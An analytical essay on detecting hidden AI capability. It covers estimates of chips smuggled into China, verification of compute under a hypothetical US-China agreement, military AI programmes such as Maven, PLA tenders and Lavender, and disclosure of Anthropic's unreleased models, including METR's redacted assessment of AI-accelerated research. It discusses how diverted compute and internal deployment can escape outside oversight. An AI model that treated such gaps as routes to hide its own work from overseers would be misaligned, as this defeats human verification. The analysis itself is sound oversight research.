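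Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates how many chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch made two separate estimates of the total, one from evidence of diversion and the other from evidence of resale.

The evidence of diversion comes from indictments and press investigations, and the alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a company that was sending it on to China. The prosecutors explicitly state only that $510 million worth arrived, although other passages in the indictment suggest that most of it did. In the second case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in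 Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may not have gone to China, and Epoch allows for that in its model.

Courts have yet to test most of these allegations, so Epoch gives them less than full weight. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators and reporters have found about 25% of the diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

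Epoch made its resale estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling the chips is legal inside China, and dealers have to advertise to find customers, so reporters could approach them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. One dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Epoch assumed that each dealer sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips per year, then added chips for buyers who bypass the dealers.

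| Estimate | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion | about 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale | about 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | about 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Much of the range in Epoch's estimate comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Its median of 530,000 diverted H100-equivalents and a detection rate of 25% imply that Epoch counted about 130,000 as found, after its discounts. The true total would be only about 165,000 if investigators had found 80% of the smuggling, but 1.3 million if they had found 10%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, for the same reason that nobody knows what share of all secret buildups outsiders have found.

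The combined range starts higher than either separate range because Epoch averages random draws from the two estimates, and both draws are rarely low at once. Averaging this way is reasonable if the two estimates go wrong for different reasons. But their evidence overlaps a little. Five small cases appear on both lists, and some of the servers that the Financial Times traced to Chinese dealers in 2025 may be the same ones prosecutors later described.

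Other estimates are similar. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. That analyst built on an earlier CNAS figure, and CNAS's work also inspired Epoch's resale model. The three estimates are therefore not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are accurate.

The evidence that AI chips are being smuggled into China is now overwhelming, but the amount is uncertain by a factor of more than five. At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power, and at the top of the range more than half. The builders have disclosed nothing, so there is no disclosure date against which to measure how early outsiders detected the buildup. The US government evidently knew about part of the trade before the public did, since the Commerce Department had put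 a hold on shipments to the company in the Supermicro case long before the indictment.

### A known total in unknown places

A simple calculation shows why observers can estimate the number of smuggled chips without finding them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. So 660,000 of them would draw:

660,000 × 1.3 kW = 858,000 kW, or about 860 MW

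If they were in one place, they would form the third-largest data centre on Epoch AI's list by IT power. A gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI. A site of nearly that size needs large substations, long rows of cooling units and years of building work, so analysts would very likely notice it.

An order of 300 chips, by contrast, draws about 0.4 MW, far too little to stand out. Even if the smuggled chips were in sites of 10 MW each, there would be 86 such sites, and the world already had about 500 data centres above that size in 2023. Satellite images would be little help in identifying which ones held smuggled chips.

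The 860 MW figure is rough. Many of the smuggled chips are newer than the H100 and do more work per watt. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the same computing power would need about 560 MW. Cooling and other equipment would add perhaps 30% to either figure. At 1.3 kW each, Epoch's full range of 290,000 to 1.6 million would need about 380 to 2,100 MW.

Totals are easier to estimate than locations because only a few companies make advanced chips, and their sales leave records. Observers can also estimate totals from the computing work being done. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the work of China's AI industry, from chatbots to video generation and surveillance, and calculates that it requires at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming that only 20% of the country's chips are in use at any moment, it estimates a total of 2.8 million. A colleague's separate count of chip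 shipments, domestic production, smuggling and rented foreign computers came to 2.7 million. The two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished.

The two results are close partly by luck. The author thought the share of busy chips could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. Still, the exercise makes it less likely that the shipment count is far off, and neither analyst needed to know where any data centre was.

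### How much could a government divert?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much computing power a government could set aside for a secret project. The estimate supports *Plan A*, a scenario the group released in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together and move nearly all their chips into data centres that the other side can inspect. The group thinks China could still divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. This is an 80% range, and the median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

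Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, argues that the two countries could find about 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of chip designers and manufacturers.

The estimate depends on the demanding assumptions that the American government carries out the plan competently and that China begins its diversion only a year before the agreement. The standard of unambiguous evidence also matters, because American officials might have strong suspicions long before they had proof. The 1.5 million figure leaves out the chance that somebody discovers the project later.

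Past experience suggests that the AI Futures Project's range may be too low. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling is about 3% of the world's computing power, twice the top of that range. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the smugglers had several years and faced much weaker enforcement, and their activities did lead to indictments. Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced chips, or 5%. They think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents in one facility would be difficult, but that nobody could rule it out. To reach 98.5%, governments would have to trace chips much better than outsiders can today, and *Plan A* assumes that they would.

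The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains very uncertain. One reader objected that the percentage is less comforting than it sounds, because 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has now, might be enough to develop extremely dangerous AI. The share is small only because the scenario expects the world to have about 200 million by 2029. The group replied that a project with so small a share would progress slowly. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to set off a runaway improvement in AI. That estimate depends on how much progress the project could make through better software, which is much harder to limit than chips.

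Tom Davidson, another critic, worries more about known chips than hidden ones. *Plan A* lets both countries keep adding computing power but restricts the research they do with it. If the agreement collapsed, they could quickly switch all of that computing power to the restricted research, even if every chip had been counted.

A gap of two million H100-equivalents, or one per cent of 200 million, would be weak evidence of cheating until investigators found out where the chips had gone. Companies could easily lose track of that many through ordinary record-keeping as they resell servers, scrap broken ones or go bankrupt, so a gap of that size would be quite likely even if nobody was cheating.

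## Military AI software, 2018 to 2026

An army can add AI to its drones or targeting without constructing a building or buying many chips, so the satellite photographs and sales records that help detect data centres are of little use for detecting military AI software. Outsiders have learned most of what they know about this software from people who worked with it and from paperwork. Google employees exposed the company's part in a Pentagon project in 2018, and Israeli intelligence officers described a targeting system called Lavender in 2024. Chinese purchasing notices partly show what China's armed forces want.

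### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up its use of machine learning, or software that learns patterns from examples. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so Maven's first job was to develop software to identify vehicles and other objects in the footage, in up to 38 categories. All of this was public, and Live Science's *Google Wants to Make Military Spy Drones Even Smarter* cites a Defense Department news release from July 2017. That summer, Maven's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, told an industry conference that the military could get such systems only by working with commercial partners, but he didn't name any.

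Conger and Cameron revealed Google's work on drone AI for the Pentagon in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* on 6 March 2018. News of the project had spread on an internal mailing list the week before, outraging some employees, and people without permission to discuss it told the reporters.

*Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018) reports that Google confirmed the story the same day. The lead time was close to zero, but only because the story forced the disclosure, much as reporters' questions in 1956 had forced the US air force to admit its interest in a reconnaissance satellite. The Pentagon declined to discuss Google's role, saying it did not name Maven's contractors. It would have given that answer whether or not Google was involved, so its refusal had a likelihood ratio of 1.

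There had been hints of Google's role in Maven. Eric Schmidt, who had just stepped down as executive chairman of Google's parent company, chaired a Pentagon advisory board whose members had advised Maven. Still, an outsider guessing the contractor in 2017 might reasonably have picked Amazon or Microsoft, which, unlike Google, already sold cloud services for secret government data.

The employees' leak established that Google was involved but revealed much less about the purpose of the work. A Google spokesperson said the company was supplying tools from TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to recognise objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for a person to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Even an accurate description of the software could not settle its purpose, because the military could use software that finds a lorry in a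 video either to watch the lorry or to bomb it. Conger and Cameron noted that Maven could follow individuals as they came and went, and that the military had reportedly been using it against the Islamic State since December.

According to Best Practice AI, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition asking for a clear policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, and a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. The Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley* describes a Defense Department shaken by the rejection and unsure how to win the industry over. The reaction came far faster than any Allied response to German rearmament in the 1920s. The Pentagon lost a supplier, but Maven continued without Google.

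### What a Chinese tender proves

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), advertise publicly for much of their AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have collected these notices for years. An early study identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment, most of them private companies founded after 2010.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses a much larger sample of 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded, published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find these notices in a larger set of military purchasing documents. They then used language models to extract the prices, bidders and winners, and checked some of the results by hand.

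The study found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract. It then credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations and looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership, but state-owned firms and defence-linked research institutes took eleven of the top fifteen places.

The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, which is small compared with the several hundred billion dollars China spends on its military each year. The total leaves out classified contracts, so it almost certainly understates what the PLA spends on AI, but the researchers also defined "AI-related" broadly enough to include virtual reality and data labelling. Their figures are better for following the trend than for estimating total spending. The PLA published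 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20% (McFaul and colleagues give 16%, which does not match their own counts).

Award notices give little detail about what the PLA is buying, so *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. A language model translated the requests, and the researchers read a large share themselves, checking the original Chinese. PLA units asked for tools to make and detect deepfakes, ways to find American ships and submarines, and a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

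A tender is strong evidence that someone in the PLA wanted a product, and an award notice shows that a supplier agreed to provide it. But the supplier may deliver late or not at all, the software may not work, and the unit may stop using it after a trial. Probasco and colleagues state that the requests do not show which projects produced something the PLA adopted.

The 9,000 documents include early notices of intent as well as formal tenders, so one purchase may appear more than once. The award sample is missing a set of contracts from early 2023. Comparing the two samples therefore does not show that the PLA bought about a third of what it asked for.

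The same caution applies to any single tender. To use invented numbers, suppose an army about to field a drone swarm would publish a request for swarm software 90% of the time, and an army only trying out ideas would do so 60% of the time. The request would then be weak evidence that a swarm was coming (a likelihood ratio of 1.5), even though it would leave no doubt that the army was interested.

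Researchers sometimes treat a request for a system as evidence that the military is using it. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe newer requests, including one from August 2025 for a system that would use a DeepSeek model to translate documents and analyse flight paths. They write that their findings show the PLA "deploying those models for military use cases", but a request doesn't prove deployment. They were arguing for tighter export controls just before a congressional committee took up the subject, though they concede that public documents cannot support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted, or show how many American chips it uses. One request they cite, from a PLA laboratory in May 2025, was for just sixteen H100s. That is a trivial amount of computing power, but the request suggests that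 the laboratory thought it could obtain chips that American rules bar from China.

### Llama and DeepSeek

Reuters reporters found some of their evidence in academic papers. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a chatbot called ChatBIT. Six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, built it by adapting Llama 2, a language model that the American company Meta lets anyone download. They meant it to gather and process intelligence and answer questions on military subjects.

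The researchers who built ChatBIT had disclosed it themselves in a paper that June, months before the Reuters article. The reporters noticed the paper and explained it to readers abroad.

Joelle Pineau, a vice-president at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT achieved much, because the researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, while large models are trained on trillions of words and word fragments. This comparison is a little unfair because Llama already had its general training, and developers often adapt a trained model with a fairly small set of examples. A better reason for doubt is that the researchers claimed ChatBIT outperformed some models about 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 but didn't explain how they had measured this. They also didn't say whether anyone was using ChatBIT.

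Meta's terms forbid military use of Llama, and the company called the PLA's use of the model unauthorised. It could do little more because it had already released the model publicly.

By the following year, attention had moved to Chinese models. Baptista and Potkin (2025), in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and purchasing records. They found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's rival model, Qwen. They acknowledged that they could not establish, for example, whether all the products in these documents had been built, or whether the PLA ever received the mine-clearing robot dogs it had advertised for in November 2024.

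Some claims in these records look weak even without outside evidence. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours for the same job. Reuters could not verify this. At that rate, the human planners would spend about 17 seconds on each scenario, so either they would not be doing serious planning or someone invented the figure for effect.

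The studies of Chinese tenders also overlap. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, gave Reuters an early copy of *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), which drew on several hundred PLA tenders. He had also been quoted as an expert in the ChatBIT story. CSET's researchers also work from PLA notices. Their agreement with Cheung suggests that both have read the notices correctly, but it is not separate evidence that the software exists.

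Reuters could not confirm Cheung's finding that military contractors were turning to Chinese chips. In the patents, 35 applications from military-linked academics cited Nvidia's A100 chip over two years, while 15 cited Huawei's Ascend. Cheung's finding could still be correct, since a patent filed in 2025 may describe work on chips the university bought years earlier.

A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. This may be true, but the tenders cannot prove it, because DeepSeek, like Meta, releases models that anyone can download. A PLA contractor could build on one without the company's help or knowledge.

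### A record that can disappear

CSET's reading of the 9,000 requests is hard to check because the documents are no longer online. Probasco and colleagues also left out references to individual requests because of their sensitivity, and invite readers to write to them instead. This is understandable, but most readers have to take the quotations on trust.

Chinese officials have known for years that foreigners read their websites. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) quotes a 2018 analysis on the website of China's state secrets agency, which warned that big data was blurring the line between confidential and ordinary information. In 2022 the Chinese cabinet told officials to prevent leaks that arise when someone combines many harmless pieces of published data, much as CSET does. Foreigners lost access to several important databases of companies and academic papers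 in 2022 and 2023.

Brussee tried to open all 13,508 government websites through connections in 14 countries. More than half were inaccessible from abroad, but he attributes most of these failures to poor networks and found deliberate blocking of foreign visitors at only about 10% of the sites. His test also covered civilian government sites, so it shows the general direction of policy but doesn't measure how much the PLA has withdrawn.

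Counts of notices will become harder to interpret if the PLA keeps publishing fewer of them. If the PLA bought as much AI in 2027 as in 2024 but published half as many notices, a count like that of McFaul and colleagues would show purchases falling by half. Officials would presumably remove the most sensitive requests first, so the rest would also make the PLA's interests look more harmless than they were.

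### Lavender

Israel had been fairly open about using AI to choose targets. In 2021 it boasted of an "AI war", and a book on AI-powered warfare came out under a pseudonym, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. The book's author was the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit. During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the military said a system called the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

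*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published on 3 April 2024 by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, described a system that marked people, whereas the Gospel was known mainly for finding buildings. It reported that Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers had relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. A companion program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when a marked man went home, often to his family.

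Abraham relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who took part in this work. The Washington Times (2024) quotes one who spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing and said that human staff were often only a "rubber stamp". Two said that early in the war they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant.

The military replied at once with a statement, printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), which confirmed that the database existed but denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack. A spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, added that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that an intelligence officer and a field commander both had to approve it. UPI (2024) found the distinction hard to follow because Israel claims the right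 to attack any member of Hamas, which makes a database of supposed members in effect a list of potential targets.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say that such tools are only a very preliminary step and that legal advisers and more senior officers review the results. This could accurately describe the rules even if the officers' account of rushed practice is also true, because a 20-second independent check still formally counts as a check. At that speed, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

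The six officers' accounts are more believable because they describe the officers' own conduct, some of which may have been illegal, and people seldom invent that kind of story about themselves. But one journalist found and interviewed all six. The Guardian's article relied on the accounts he had shared, so it and the +972 Magazine article amount to one investigation. Officers willing to talk to +972, which calls Israel's campaign in Gaza a high-tech killing campaign, are also more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy with what they saw, and their units may not have been typical.

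Fortune (2024) repeated the claims the next day but could not verify them. Human Rights Watch (2024) later examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding supports the officers' doubts about the system's accuracy but does not show how long anyone spent checking a name. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

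Investigators of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak could at least map where the victims had been. In Gaza, a ruined house shows where a bomb fell, but not whether software had selected the man inside as a target or how closely an officer had reviewed his file.

### What a supplier can see

By 2026, Maven was a targeting system supplied by Palantir, an American data-analysis company. It reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude during that year's war with Iran.

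The company that makes an AI model may know little about what the model does inside a military targeting system. If a strike hit the wrong building and reporters asked whether the model had helped choose the target, the company might honestly say it did not know. The firm that supplied the targeting system might say its own software had worked properly.

An outsider would learn little about what happened from either answer. The maker could truthfully say the same thing whether the model had picked the building or only summarised weather reports. The other firm could be right and still have contributed to the mistake, because software can work as designed and pass on an outdated record. That firm would also have an obvious interest in the answer.

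It is plausible that an AI company would not know what its model did in a strike, because suppliers often lose track of how their products are used or who has them. Meta could not see how people used Llama once they had downloaded it, and Nvidia told Reuters that it cannot track individual resales of its products. An AI company can monitor how its own staff use an unreleased model, but when the same model runs inside another company's product for a military customer, the customer probably holds most of the records. Google's employees could tell reporters about Maven in 2018 because the company at least knew what it was supplying and to whom. If nobody at an AI company knows what its model did in a strike, nobody there can leak it, and reporters would need a source in the armed forces or at the firm supplying the targeting system.

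## Unreleased models at AI companies, 2025 to 2026

An AI company knows a great deal about the models it has not released. Its staff can use a new model in their own work, which is called internal deployment, long before customers can. Satellite images don't reveal this use because the model runs in data centres the company already uses. Outsiders can roughly estimate a company's computing power, but they can't determine from that what it has trained.

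### The Mythos leak

Late on 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left unpublished files in an online data store that anyone could search (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had found the files separately. Pauwels counted close to 3,000 files that had never appeared on the company's news or research pages. Many were discarded banners and logos, but one was a draft blog post announcing a model called Claude Mythos.

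The leak happened because Anthropic's blog software made every uploaded file public unless somebody changed the setting. Anthropic blamed "human error" and closed the file store to public searches after Fortune told it about the problem.

According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training Mythos, which was by far its most powerful model and well ahead of every other model at hacking. The company planned to give it first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their own software. Anthropic confirmed in the same Fortune article that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers, and called the model a step change.

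| Event | Date | Time since Fortune's report |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune's report, with Anthropic's confirmation | 26 March 2026 | none |
| Official announcement and limited release of Mythos | April 2026 | 6 to 35 days |
| General release of Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model open to the public | 9 June 2026 | 75 days |

The lead time was therefore zero, because the report itself forced the disclosure, as happened with Google's work on Project Maven. Without the leak, Anthropic would presumably have kept quiet until April, so the researchers and Fortune brought the disclosure forward by one to five weeks. The 75 days are instead the notice the public had before anyone could use such a model, which was useful to, for example, a bank that wanted to repair its software first.

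The draft was right about the model's existence and the release plan. Anthropic at first restricted Mythos to cybersecurity professionals through a programme called Project Glasswing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The draft's claims about the model's power were weaker evidence because Anthropic had written them for a product launch, but its later behaviour supported them. When it released Fable 5, it blocked answers in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity and passed most of those questions to a weaker model. A company that had merely exaggerated its model's power would have had little reason to annoy customers with these restrictions.

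### Can anyone rely on accidents?

A leaked draft is excellent evidence of an unreleased model, because companies rarely prepare a web page with headings and a publication date for a model that does not exist. The absence of a leak is only very weak evidence that there is no such model. If companies accidentally exposed one unreleased model in ten, an invented figure that is probably too high, finding no leak would lower the odds of a hidden model by only a tenth.

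This kind of accident also tends to reveal a model that the company was about to announce anyway, because staff write launch posts for upcoming launches. They don't need one for a model that the company means to keep for its own researchers, which is the sort of model an outside observer would most like to hear about.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. Outsiders learned these dates from an evaluator's report on 5 November, not from a leak. By then the July model had been finished for about three to four months.

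### How fast the research was going

The Mythos leak also revealed nothing about how quickly Anthropic was producing better models. That speed matters because AI can help with AI research. If each model speeds up work on the next one, a company's unreleased models could get much further ahead of those the public has seen.

The evaluator was METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It accepts no payment for its work, but the companies give it access and let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that Anthropic had agreed to share. Like the Allied inspectors in Germany, METR therefore doesn't count as an outside observer.

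METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a small number of requests. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to.

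METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks, such as coding problems, have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and its team did not all agree.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa points out that other assumptions about how hard the test questions are give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

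The philosopher Toby Ord offered another reading, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls the strongest objection. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After accounting for that jump, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. The unreleased models' scores weaken this objection somewhat, because they made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. The public evidence alone shows that Anthropic sped up, but its progress could have been well below twice as fast. The case for a doubling depends heavily on evidence the public has not seen.

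| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Forecast for 2026 by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's safety document for its Opus 5.5 model, some weeks before METR's report | at least 1.5 times |
| METR, from test scores | 1.9 times |
| METR, from all its evidence | about 2 times |
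| Ord, from the same test scores | about 1.4 times |

These figures don't all measure quite the same thing, but Anthropic's published statements were closer to METR's result than Greenblatt's forecast was, and he has since said that he was seriously wrong. Mowshowitz explains that the speed-up was easy to miss from outside because someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. But Rodriguez mentions an economist, Karthik Tadepalli, who used public data to test METR's result, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced.

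### Was AI the cause?

METR was confident that Anthropic's speed-up did not come from faster growth in its computing power for training. It attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to the company's use of AI in its research, though this estimate was subjective and much of the reasoning behind it is secret. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This sounds inconsistent with progress that only doubled, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how both could be true. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers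 also need computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes that it matters as much as their labour:

software progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because researchers use up the easy ideas first and each new one takes more work.

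The result is close to the staff's figure of 12, so the staff's claim and METR's estimate are compatible. This is not strong confirmation, because employees voted in the polls with emoji reactions and METR treated their answers as very loose evidence. The calculation also depends on a simple formula that nobody has tested at this speed.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR warned that the public now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

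Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained further in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap". He argued that competitors would then accelerate too, worsening the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

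This is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods, but a less convincing one for hiding totals. KSL reports that the redactions also limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Outside readers, unlike METR, can't tell which redactions protected a method and which spared the company embarrassment. METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them.

The November terms were still better than those of an earlier review, because readers at least knew that something was missing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews, the public might see only the favourable ones.

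### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic publishes risk reports every few months under its own safety policy. These are its closest equivalent to a regular declaration about its internal models. METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too vaguely worded to reveal much about the level of risk.

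The next report came out in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is a threshold in the company's policy. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but acknowledged that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

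The public sentence was accurate as a best guess, but it left out almost everything a reader needed. Anthropic could have written the same words if the figure had been 1.2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and KSL quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about the threshold, saying those models had plausibly already crossed it.

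### The threshold, and the statement of 10 November

Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, sets two conditions. The first is that the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that AI is plausibly the reason, rather than, for example, more computing power. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic planned to have made its models much harder to steal, and to be monitoring its own AI development closely, by the time it met both conditions.

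The words "or expect" make the August statement harder to defend, because they meant the company did not have to wait until it had measured the doubling. With an estimate just under two and better models in training, it could reasonably have expected to reach two.

At the start of November, Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's assessment followed on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in the project or seen the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

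Cotra was therefore four days ahead of the official disclosure. The inference came from public documents, but it depended on an assessment that the company had invited and edited.

METR and Anthropic now agreed that the threshold had been met or nearly met, but they did not agree on whether current models had already doubled the pace. If the doubling was still only expected in November, the August report's "not yet" was correct. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether the pace had doubled.

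Anthropic had motives both to understate and to overstate the figure. A low figure postponed its safety commitments, while a high one could attract investors, though a company that misleads investors can be sued. Its admission in November is easier to believe than its reassurance in August, mainly because METR had examined the private figures by then. Rodriguez notes that the company had said only that it was evaluating the implications of crossing the threshold, not what it would do about it.

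### What companies have to disclose

Much of this information is public because Anthropic chose to release it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credited the company for revealing a lot in August that it did not have to, assuming it had not left out the worst.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to a rule on internal deployment. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

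The public does not get those summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests. A company has to publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to somebody else. A model used only inside the company needs no public report. The law also doesn't require a company to publish how fast its research is going. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A best guess of "less than 2" would probably fall within that exception.

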